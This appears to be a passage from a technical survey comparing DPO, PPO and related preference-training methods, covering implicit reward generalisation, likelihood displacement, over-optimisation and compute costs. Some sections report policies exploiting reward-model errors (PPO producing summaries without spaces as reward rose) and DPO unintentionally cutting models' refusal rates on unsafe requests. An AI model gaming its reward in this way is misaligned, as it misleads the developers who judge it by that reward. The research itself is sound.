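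The proof is also less general than the table suggests. Achieving the lowest error requires searching for the best set of k features, which is impractical when d is large. Penalizing large weights is practical but has a weaker guarantee. DPO's error is known to be at least of order d/n only when the number of comparisons, n, is at least about d², and with that many comparisons the penalty's guarantee is no better than DPO's. Developers usually use neither technique to train reward models, and the theorem doesn't extend directly to responses of three or more tokens.

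The experimental evidence is stronger than the theorem. The researchers trained GPT-2 large both as a reward model and with DPO, using the same 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons. They did this once with labels for the better response and once with labels for the safer one. With both kinds of label, the reward model learned more from small datasets than the DPO model did. Huang and colleagues had found a similar gap in their summarisation experiments.

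Studies of larger models have found similar results. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) tested models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the gap tends to appear even when the two models have the same data, loss and starting network, and differ only in how they calculate the reward.

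Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards often generalise worse when the tokens in the test responses differ from those in training. They disagree that implicit rewards do worse because writing a good response is harder than recognising one, since a model can rank responses by their probabilities without being able to write the best one itself. This challenges part of Swamy and colleagues' account of why RLHF does better, but not their finding that it does.

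RLHF starts with a more accurate reward model, but Ivison and colleagues found that greater accuracy doesn't always produce a better policy.

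## Failures in training and their repairs

DPO can make good responses less likely even as its loss falls, and the model it trains can keep getting better at ranking held-out pairs after its responses have started to get worse. PPO can exploit errors in its reward model, and separate runs of the same recipe can give quite different results. Some repairs for DPO change only the data or the loss, while others bring back a reward model, text generation during training, or both.

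### Chosen responses that become less likely

In the earlier example, the DPO loss on a pair fell to 0.554 when the chosen response gained 2 in log-probability and the rejected one lost 1. With β = 0.1, the loss would fall just as far if the chosen response lost 3 and the rejected one lost 6, because the margin would still be 0.1 × (−3 + 6) = 0.3. But the chosen response would then be only 5% as likely as it was before training, and the probability lost by both would go to responses outside the pair.

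Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, consider this likelihood displacement harmless if the probability shifts to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse responses.

Some displacement is normal. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so those responses resemble samples from that model. Averaged over such samples, log(π / π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is zero at the start and negative once the policy changes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates on summarisation rose at first as this average fell, and dropped only when it fell further. The KL argument doesn't depend on the DPO loss, so it also applies to PPO when training starts from the same kind of model.

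The harmful kind appears even in tiny experiments. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models on one prompt at a time, with one single-word response preferred over another. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings such as "yes" became more likely. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes", the opposite answer, became more likely.

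The reason lies in how a language model chooses its next token. It stores a vector for every token and gives high scores to tokens whose vectors align with its internal state. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes that state along the difference between their vectors, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out. Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, −1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (0, −1). A step in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers the score of "Never" and raises the score of "Yes". Real training also changes the vectors, but *Unintentional Unalignment* gives the same rule for which other tokens gain most.

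A similar shift undid some of the safety training of two chat models. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2B to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and the researchers labeled refusals as preferred over other responses. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a small reward model chose between them. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on unseen prompts.

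These pairs came from the models being trained, so generating pairs with the starting policy doesn't prevent displacement. IPO gave similar results in the single-word tests, so it doesn't prevent displacement either. The experiments compare versions of DPO only with one another, so they don't show whether PPO-based RLHF would have done better with the same labels.

### Filtering the pairs or adding a likelihood term

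One repair is to remove the pairs that cause the most displacement. Razin and colleagues identify them with a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. Computing the scores takes one pass over the dataset. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, with scores that differed between groups. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement.

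In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but the rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals tended to have the highest scores.

Adding a likelihood term keeps all the data. The simplest version adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, −log π(y⁺ | x), to the DPO loss. DPO-Positive, a variant from 2024, instead subtracts

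λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁺ | x)))

from the difference in log-ratios before multiplying by β. In the example in which the chosen response lost 3 and the rejected one lost 6, λ = 1 reduces the difference from 3 to 0 and puts the loss back at its starting value of 0.693. A larger λ would push it higher still.

The SFT term also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rates more. Filtering suits a narrow goal such as refusal, for which a small set of clear pairs may be enough. On a general dataset, discarding most pairs could do more harm than the displacement. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often worked well for general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there.

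### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it still over-optimises. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses. SLiC stops rewarding a pair once its margin is large enough. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

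For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With a weak KL constraint, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass over the data. The smallest model was affected most. IPO over-optimised least, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. That fits IPO's design, because its loss sets a fixed target for each pair and doesn't reward the policy for going past it. The protection is probably weaker at the very small values of τ that worked best for Gorbatovski and colleagues.

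The curves roughly follow a formula first used for RLHF:

R(d) = d · (a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, R is the measure of quality, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then declines. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the fit is evidence that quality peaks but not that it follows this particular curve.

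Rafailov and colleagues blame the weakness shown in Xu and colleagues' three-response example, which is that preference pairs constrain too little of the policy. They add that even two contradictory labels on A and B leave the probability of a third response unconstrained. When they trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

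Over-optimisation is hard to notice from the usual training statistics. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HH-RLHF with DPO and measured its accuracy on held-out pairs and its win rate against the reference model. As KL divergence increased, accuracy kept rising while the win rate peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward model, the reward and the win rate rose together throughout the range they tested. DPO had the higher win rate at low KL divergence, so its problem in this experiment appeared only as the model moved further from the reference.

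*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports the same pattern for DPO with Pythia 2.8B. Win rate and ranking accuracy both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best validation loss may therefore train for too long. Stopping early is the easiest repair, but choosing when to stop requires generating responses and having a person or model judge them.

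Growing response length is one visible form of over-optimisation, because human raters often prefer longer answers and DPO can amplify that preference. Rafailov and colleagues tested a loss that penalises length, which changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In their experiments, length explained more of the variation in implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or little room to move from the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

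### How well implicit rewards judge new text

A DPO policy's implicit reward is trained on the same labels as an explicit reward model, but it is often less accurate on new responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* found no difference between the two on held-out pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit reward model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit reward model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

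Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
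| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit rewards were clearly better when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, the implicit rewards did as well or better. The two papers' results differ on UltraFeedback's held-out pairs, where Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points. Differences in the models or tuning could explain the discrepancy.

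A smaller experiment from 2025 shows that an implicit reward can fail when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues wrote four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing, then trained an explicit and an implicit reward to prefer agreement. Both were perfect on those sentences. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

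Guessing would have scored 50%, so on the new wording the implicit reward had learned the reverse of the preference. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position sum to one, so making one way of agreeing more likely can make another less likely, and making one way of disagreeing less likely can make its paraphrases more likely. An explicit reward model instead scores the internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

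One experiment tested the argument that a model can rank responses without being able to write good ones. It trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to prefer valid routes, which visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than the explicit reward model, but its policy never generated a valid route. This supports the argument, though the difficulty of writing good responses could still hurt DPO's policies in other ways.

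Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained explicit and implicit rewards from the same Pythia models, using labels from a larger reward model as the ground truth. The explicit reward's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones, and it was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. When the researchers randomly flipped labels, only the implicit reward could memorise them. A policy's greater flexibility may thus help it fit noise as well as preferences.

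A less accurate judge also affects what a policy learns from new responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* started from a Gemma 2B model with a length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1% after offline DPO. Two more rounds of DPO on new responses raised this to 13.9% when an explicit reward model judged the responses, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did. The result comes from one small model, but the two runs differed only in the judge.

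Ranking accuracy by likelihood measures how often the policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, without comparing either to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* found that most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. On one validation set, the DPO-trained models Zephyr and Tülu 2 each scored 42%, and Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF, scored 40%. After adjustment for length, all three scored 53% or 54%, so the failure isn't specific to DPO. A perfectly trained policy would have scored above 90% for most values of β.

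DPO mostly widens the gap between responses in pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. When validation loss was lowest, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. If the reference model's log-odds favour the rejected response by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.31 when c = 10 and 0.007 when c = 50. Long responses can easily differ by 50 in log-probability, so the average loss can fall far without correcting such pairs. Ranking accuracy is a poor measure of quality, though, since RLHF's best policy can also rank these pairs wrongly.

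### Reward exploitation and unstable runs in PPO

Researchers measured over-optimisation in RLHF before they measured it in DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model in place of human labelers and trained a second reward model on its judgements. They then optimised against the second model and scored the results with the first. Optimising too far could lower the score from the first model. The constants in the curves relating that score to the amount of optimisation changed smoothly with the second model's size.

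The KL penalty limits this problem but, according to Rafailov and colleagues, hasn't been enough to prevent it. In an extreme case, Huang and colleagues' PPO runs produced summaries without spaces. The failure couldn't be detected from the reward, which was rising, and failures in DPO can't be detected from rising accuracy either.

He et al. report a less obvious sign of exploitation. When they trained several online methods with progressively weaker KL constraints, the policies' agreement with held-out human preferences eventually fell below 50%. They attribute this partly to exploitation of the reward model. The drop may overstate the harm, because Tang et al.'s online policies also ranked fewer than half of the stored pairs correctly, yet wrote better responses than the offline policies did.

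The same paper gives a rare measure of how much each method's results vary between runs. He and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B and used GPT-5.2 to judge its responses against those of the SFT model. The HH-RLHF column gives the mean and standard deviation over three random seeds. The standard errors in the other column are about 1.6 points.

| Method | HH-RLHF win rate | AlpacaEval 2 after UltraFeedback |
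|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 69.1% |
| IPO | 84.5% ± 0.6 | 72.8% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% ± 1.8 | 68.9% |
| PPO | 80.9% ± 3.0 | 72.5% |
| RLOO | 84.6% ± 1.2 | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% ± 1.9 | 74.2% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% ± 0.8 | 78.4% |

PPO scored 3.4 points below DPO on one dataset and 3.4 points above it on the other, and either gap could be noise. But PPO's results on HH-RLHF varied six times as much as DPO's. With three seeds each, a difference in spread this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

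Online DPO, RLOO and GRPO also varied more than offline DPO, so part of the instability probably comes from training on newly generated responses, regardless of the loss function. PPO varied the most, which is consistent with NVIDIA's suspicion that the value network makes training less stable. Averages can obscure the occasional run that fails completely, such as Ivison and colleagues' PPO run on Llama 3, which finished below the SFT model.

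PPO's results also depend on the KL coefficient, β. Changing β moved PPO's average score by one point in the early Tülu 3 tests and by about two in Xu and colleagues' programming tests, where DPO's average moved by less than one. This is weak evidence that PPO is more sensitive to β than DPO, because β has a different practical effect in each method and the researchers tried different ranges. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiments, β also determined whether DPO over-optimised.

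### Repairs that need a reward model or new responses

Offline DPO needs only stored pairs, the policy and the reference model. The table shows which repairs preserve that.

| Repair | Main problem addressed | Separate reward model | New responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out similar pairs | Likelihood displacement | No | No |
| SFT term or DPO-Positive | Likelihood displacement | No | No |
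| IPO or early stopping | Over-optimisation | No | No |
| DP3O | Weak judgement and noisy labels | Yes | No |
| HyPO | Drift from the reference model | No | Yes |
| Ultra-DPO | Over-optimisation | No | Yes |
| Iterative DPO with a reward model | Weak judgement and outdated pairs | Yes | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues propose distilled preference probability policy optimization (DP3O), which first trains an explicit reward model on the stored pairs and then runs DPO on the same pairs with softer labels. If p is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is better, DP3O trains the policy to predict α + (1 − α)p instead of 1. For example, if p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.8, the same as DPO's target if labelers had split 80–20. As a result, even a pair with a single label no longer pushes the policy towards certainty.

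Zhang and colleagues compared DP3O with offline DPO and three rounds of iterative DPO on Pythia 2.8B, and repeated the test with some labels flipped. Scores are the average of two win rates, one against the starting model and one against the dataset's chosen responses.

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
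| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With the original labels, DP3O was nearly five points behind iterative DPO, although the paper describes the two as comparable. It closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO without generating any text. Its advantage over DPO was smaller on larger models, at 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral 7B and 1.1 for Llama 3 8B, with no difference on MT-Bench.

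The ranking reversed when 45% of the reward model's training labels were flipped. The reward model's errors then drove iterative DPO's policy well below its starting point. Iterative DPO's own labels record only which new response the reward model preferred, not how close the choice was. DP3O keeps the reward model's uncertainty and trains only on stored responses, so it had less opportunity to amplify the errors. A reward model is therefore a useful repair only when the labels are good enough to train it.

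Ultra-DPO avoids a reward model by using the policy's own implicit reward. Alongside the usual DPO update, the policy generates several responses to each prompt. Training raises the probability of those with above-average implicit rewards, as GRPO would with a learned reward. A separate KL penalty with coefficient β₂ limits this second update. He et al. got the best results when β₂ was smaller than the β in the DPO loss, so that the second update, on net, pushed the policy further in the direction it had already moved.

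This seems likely to cause over-optimisation, and when β₂ was close to zero, KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell. With a moderate β₂, though, Ultra-DPO beat every other method tested. On HH-RLHF, it needed only half of the labels to beat the offline direct methods trained on all of them, possibly because the implicit reward's accuracy levelled off at about half of the labels, while response quality kept improving with more training data. The result comes from the method's developers, who tested it on one 7-billion-parameter model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that implicit rewards may be unreliable when the wording changes. Ultra-DPO needs no reward model, but it has to generate a group of responses at every step, so it loses much of offline DPO's simplicity.

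## What each method costs to run

Offline DPO needs about half as much memory as PPO and much less software. In two published comparisons, PPO took seven to nine times as long. PPO spends most of its running time generating responses, which online DPO also has to do. The direct methods reduce the amount of tuning and labeling much less.

### Memory

Training a network takes about eight times as much memory as running it. In a common setup, which uses the Adam optimiser and 2-byte numbers for most calculations, each trained parameter needs 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes.

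The table applies these figures to networks with 7 billion parameters each. Its values are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out activations (the intermediate results a network stores during training) and the caches a network uses to generate text.

| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, IPO or KTO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| The same, with stored reference probabilities | Policy | – | 112 GB |
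| GRPO, when a program checks the answers | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO, with a reward model | Policy | Reference and reward models | 140 GB |
| PPO | Policy and value network | Reference and reward models | 252 GB |

PPO needs 126 GB more memory than DPO. The value network takes 112 GB of that, and the reward model takes only 14 GB because it stays frozen. These figures imply that DPO or GRPO needs at least two 80 GB GPUs and PPO needs at least four.

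DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so developers can run the reference model over the dataset once, store the probability of each response, and remove the model from memory before training. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports almost identical training losses when this method is combined with processing the chosen and rejected responses separately, which keeps fewer activations in memory at once. With KTO, developers also have to store probabilities for its mismatched prompts and responses. PPO can't use this method because the policy generates the responses during training.

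PPO's frozen networks are also easier to accommodate than its value network. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can compress frozen networks or run them on separate machines because they need no gradients. The gap shrinks when developers train small adapters instead of whole networks, since almost every parameter is then frozen.

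Online training also needs memory for caches, which the table leaves out. While a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. By Besta and colleagues' formula, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, such as Llama 2 7B, needs about half a megabyte per token. Generating 64 responses at once, each 2,048 tokens long including the prompt, would take about 69 GB. Many newer models need less because their attention heads share some of these results. Online systems often keep a second copy of the policy for generation, which adds 14 GB.

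### Why generating responses takes so long

PPO does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per response token as DPO, but this isn't the main reason it takes longer to run. Suppose that running a network over one token takes 1 unit of compute. Besta and colleagues estimate that the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about 2 more. For each response token, DPO uses 3 units on the policy and 1 on the reference model, for a total of 4. PPO uses 1 to generate the token, 3 to run the reference model, reward model and value network, and 6 to update the policy and value network, for a total of 10.

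DPO trains on two responses per prompt, while PPO often trains on only one. In that case, if all the responses are equally long and the networks are the same size, DPO needs 80% as much compute per prompt as PPO.

Ivison and colleagues trained DPO for three passes over their UltraFeedback pairs and PPO for one pass over the same prompts. By this count, DPO needed 24 units per prompt and PPO needed 16, including 6 for training the reward model. Yet DPO took nine hours, while PPO took three days plus about ten hours for the reward model.

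Training and generation differ in how much of the work a GPU can do at once. During training, every token of a response is already known, so a network can process all of them in parallel. When the policy writes a response, each token depends on the tokens before it, so a 500-token response takes about 500 runs of the network in sequence. Each run does too little arithmetic to use the GPU fully.

Generating many responses together makes better use of the hardware, but some responses finish long before others. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, found that the median response in a million real chatbot conversations was 378 tokens long, while 5% of responses exceeded 1,373. A batch of 64 would include about three that long, and the update usually has to wait for them. In one of the paper's measurements, a machine still generating 24 responses produced 1,453 tokens per second, while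 another with only one left produced 103.

Wang and colleagues report that generation takes more than 68% of RLHF training time. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, it took more than 95%. Even at 68%, training would be less than 1.5 times as fast if every other step took no time, so simplifying the loss or removing the value network can't save much time on its own.

### Published running times

The table gives running times for DPO and PPO from two projects at the Allen Institute for AI. A node is one server, usually with eight GPUs. The last two rows are consecutive stages in training the released Tülu 3 models, not a comparison of the methods.

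| Model | DPO | Reward model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B | 9 hours | About 10 hours | 3 days |
| Tülu 3, comparison during development | 4 hours, one node | – | 28 hours, two nodes |
| Tülu 3 8B, released model | 10 hours, 8 GPUs | 9 hours, 8 GPUs | 65 hours, 8 GPUs |
| Tülu 3 70B, released model | 19 hours, 64 GPUs | – | 60 hours, 48 GPUs |

The second row is the clearest comparison because both methods used the same prompts and the hardware is known. PPO took seven times as long on twice as many nodes, using 56 node-hours compared with 4 for DPO. For Tülu 2, PPO and its reward model together took about nine times as long as DPO. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on a 256-size pod of Google's TPUv3 chips, but they don't say whether they ran DPO on a pod of the same size or half that size, so the difference in machine time could be greater.

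For the released models, PPO used 6.5 times as many GPU-hours as DPO at 8 billion parameters and 2.4 times as many at 70 billion. However, PPO served a different purpose, which was to train the DPO model further on mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check. The team also chose checkpoints from before the end of each PPO run, so shorter runs might have been enough.

PPO was faster than DPO in at least one published set of timings. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* reports a PPO run of 106 minutes and a DPO run of 150, each on a single GPU.

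But that 2025 paper ran PPO on an A100 and DPO on an A40, a slower GPU, and it trained only adapters for DPO. The two times are therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves.

### The software that online training needs

Offline DPO can run on almost the same software as supervised fine-tuning. Online training also needs a fast text generation system, a way to copy new weights into it, and a scheduler that moves responses between the policy, the reward model and the training code.

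Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. The training code ran as one program, while the generator, reference model and reward model ran separately under Ray, a tool for coordinating work across machines. The vLLM program generated the responses, and the system copied new weights directly from the training GPUs to the generation GPUs. Their online DPO runs used the same setup as GRPO, so DPO's simpler loss did little to simplify it.

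Developers also have to decide how to divide GPUs between generation and training. If each has its own GPUs, one group can sit idle while the other works. More commonly, frameworks such as VeRL and RLHFuse run every stage in turn on the same GPUs, as *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes. This avoids reserving GPUs for one stage, but the stages use the hardware unevenly, as *OPPO* (2025) found for PPO.

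Small mistakes in the code, such as leaving dropout on, can also ruin a PPO run. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so a token's probability during the update can differ from its probability when the policy generated it, even if the weights haven't changed. PPO may then clip every update to zero, which is why Tülu 3 turned dropout off.

Ivison and colleagues ran into a different problem when they generated 512 responses at a time and trained on them in groups of 64. Their code, like most PPO implementations, calculated the value network's predictions once for the whole batch. Those predictions were out of date by the later groups, which made training severely unstable. Recalculating them for each group fixed the instability.

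Online runs also need closer monitoring. Developers track KL divergence and response length as well as the reward, and they test checkpoints during training. The Tülu 3 team tested its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and its 70-billion-parameter model every 40. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw the variety of their models' word choices collapse during online training on mathematics, and adding a loss term to prevent this didn't reliably work. DPO needs checkpoint tests too, but developers can run them after training.

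### Training without a value network

In the 7-billion-parameter calculation, dropping the value network reduces PPO's memory from 252 GB to 140 GB and its arithmetic per token from 10 units to 6. *Back to Basics* argues that this needn't lower quality, because PPO's safeguards were designed for policies that start out nearly random. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates are less noisy.

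The paper tested this argument on models based on Llama 7B. Removing PPO's clipping made no meaningful difference, and clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average. PPO earned less reward when its advantage estimates relied more on the value network's predictions and less on the actual outcome. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 points in win rate across the paper's models and datasets. A weak PPO baseline may partly explain the largest of these leads, but NVIDIA's experiments at 70 billion parameters also favoured REINFORCE over PPO.

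Dropping the value network saves less time than memory. If generation takes 95% of a run, dropping the network shortens the run by at most 5%. GRPO and some REINFORCE variants may need more generation than PPO because they use several responses to each prompt. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO would need 48 units of arithmetic per prompt, compared with PPO's 10 for a single response. Developers can offset this by using fewer prompts.

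Besta and colleagues still see a use for the value network because it assigns credit to individual tokens more precisely than GRPO does. They cite VAPO, a recent method that reintroduced the value network for training reasoning models.

### Faster generation

Larger batches are the simplest way to speed up generation. When Ivison and colleagues increased the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 512, PPO's training time fell from 60 hours to 12. That is close to DPO's nine hours, though PPO also needed a reward model.

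The average score was 0.6 points lower with the larger batches, a drop equal to most of the slower run's lead over DPO. A compromise run with 256 prompts per batch and four responses per prompt took 32 hours and recovered half of that loss, though differences this small could be noise.

Developers can also generate and train at the same time. The system in *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) trains on each response as soon as it is finished, without waiting for the rest of the batch. If generation takes 60 minutes and training 40, overlapping them perfectly would cut the total from 100 minutes to 60. Overlap alone can at most halve the time, but the paper reports more than twofold speedups because the system also no longer waits for the slowest response in each batch.

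That overlap stays within a single iteration. The Tülu 3 team overlapped successive iterations by training on one batch while generating the next, so the policy always learned from slightly outdated responses. *OPPO* warns that asynchronous training can harm convergence.

Wang and colleagues speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the policy checks them all in one forward pass, without changing the distribution of responses. They also move unfinished responses from busy machines to idle ones. In their example with 24 responses on one machine and 1 on another, moving five from the first to the second raised the combined speed from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

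Semi-online DPO can generate responses in much larger batches. If the generator's weights change only every 100 updates, and each update uses 64 prompts, the system can generate responses to 6,400 prompts in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues found that mathematics results held up at this interval, but they don't report running times and say the speedup depends on the implementation. PPO can't use such a long interval as easily, because its clipping is designed for a policy that has changed only a little since generating the responses.

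### Tuning

PPO has more settings to get right. *Tulu 3* lists 18 for PPO and 7 for DPO, although developers leave many at standard values. PPO can also fail more abruptly. In Ivison and colleagues' pilot experiments, the policy sometimes collapsed when trained for more than one pass over the prompts, and it became unstable when trained for several passes over each batch of responses.

DPO's results can depend heavily on its few settings, so one run is rarely enough. A search over six values of β and three learning rates, about the size that Gorbatovski and colleagues used for most losses, takes 18 runs. DPO took 4 node-hours per run in the Tülu 3 comparison, so this search would take 72 node-hours, more than a single PPO run. But PPO needs tuning too. The Tülu 3 team considered four values of β and two warm-up schedules for it, and trying every combination would take 448 node-hours. DPO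 therefore keeps its advantage in running time if developers tune both methods. The stored reference probabilities work for every value of β, so a search has to calculate them only once.

The best settings can change with the data. In tests of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ reduced the average score from 72.7 to 71.2 on one mixture of preference data and raised it from 71.1 to 74.4 on another. A developer who changes the dataset may have to repeat part of the search for good settings. At this size, each full DPO run takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, so testing even four learning rates would take more GPU-hours than the final PPO run did.

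### Making and refreshing preference data

Running times for offline DPO leave out the time spent generating and rating the responses in its preference pairs. For each prompt, the Tülu 3 team sampled responses from four models, and GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well it followed instructions. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random response with a lower average became the rejected one. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 271,409 pairs, which implies roughly a million generated responses. It set the PPO runs in its comparison to generate 300,000.

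PPO also needs preference pairs, to train its reward model. When the pairs go out of date, offline DPO needs new ones and a person or a model to judge them. PPO can keep using the same reward model, though its scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

Generating new data can be worth the expense. The Tülu 3 team took the prompts from three public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, and generated new responses and ratings for them. DPO performed better when trained on the new versions, and including responses from the team's own SFT model also helped. Using more prompts improved results too, but expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by forming several pairs from the four responses to each prompt brought no clear improvement.

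Developers can save money on the model that judges the training data. On 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, DPO models scored an average of 57.3 when GPT-4o judged the data, 56.9 with the smaller GPT-4o mini, and 56.6 with the open model Llama 3.1 70B. A developer who already runs a large open model could therefore label the data without paying for an outside one, and lose less than a point.

### Pairs and single ratings

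The single-response ratings KTO uses are cheapest to collect when users supply them anyway. For example, a thumbs-up button in a chat product costs almost nothing per click. But the clicks are a selective sample, because most users don't rate most responses.

KTO's saving on data is less certain when developers pay people to label it. Someone who compares two responses has to read both, so reading 1,000 responses produces either 500 pairs or 1,000 single ratings. KTO can split those 500 pairs into 1,000 good and bad examples, so it gets the same amount of training data either way. Ranking more than two responses at once lowers the cost per pair. Some InstructGPT labelers ranked nine, which yields four pairs for every response read, although pairs that share responses are less informative than separate ones.

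Single ratings also require labelers to use the same standard. A strict labeler and a lenient one may agree about which of two responses is better but disagree about whether either is good. Single ratings may therefore need clearer instructions or more labelers per response than comparisons do.

Labels for DPO and KTO may cost the same when a model does the judging. For the Tülu 3 data, GPT-4o rated each response on a numerical scale, and the team then turned the ratings into pairs. DPO used two of the four responses to each prompt. KTO could have trained on all four, once the developers had chosen a cutoff score between good and bad responses.

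## What developers of published models chose

Several developers of open models adopted DPO in 2023 and 2024, and some then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an online method for tasks whose answers a program can check. Recent recipes often combine RLVR with a separate method for teaching general preferences. The Allen Institute for AI and Switzerland's Project Apertus use DPO for this, while NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning with a reward model.

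| Model | Developer | Stages, in order | Source of the preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI | SFT, reward model, PPO | Model responses, ranked by people |
| Zephyr (2023) | Hugging Face | SFT, DPO | Other models' responses, rated by GPT-4 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Meta | Six rounds of reward model, SFT and DPO | Meta's latest models, compared by people |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Allen Institute for AI | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Its own SFT model and others, rated by GPT-4o |
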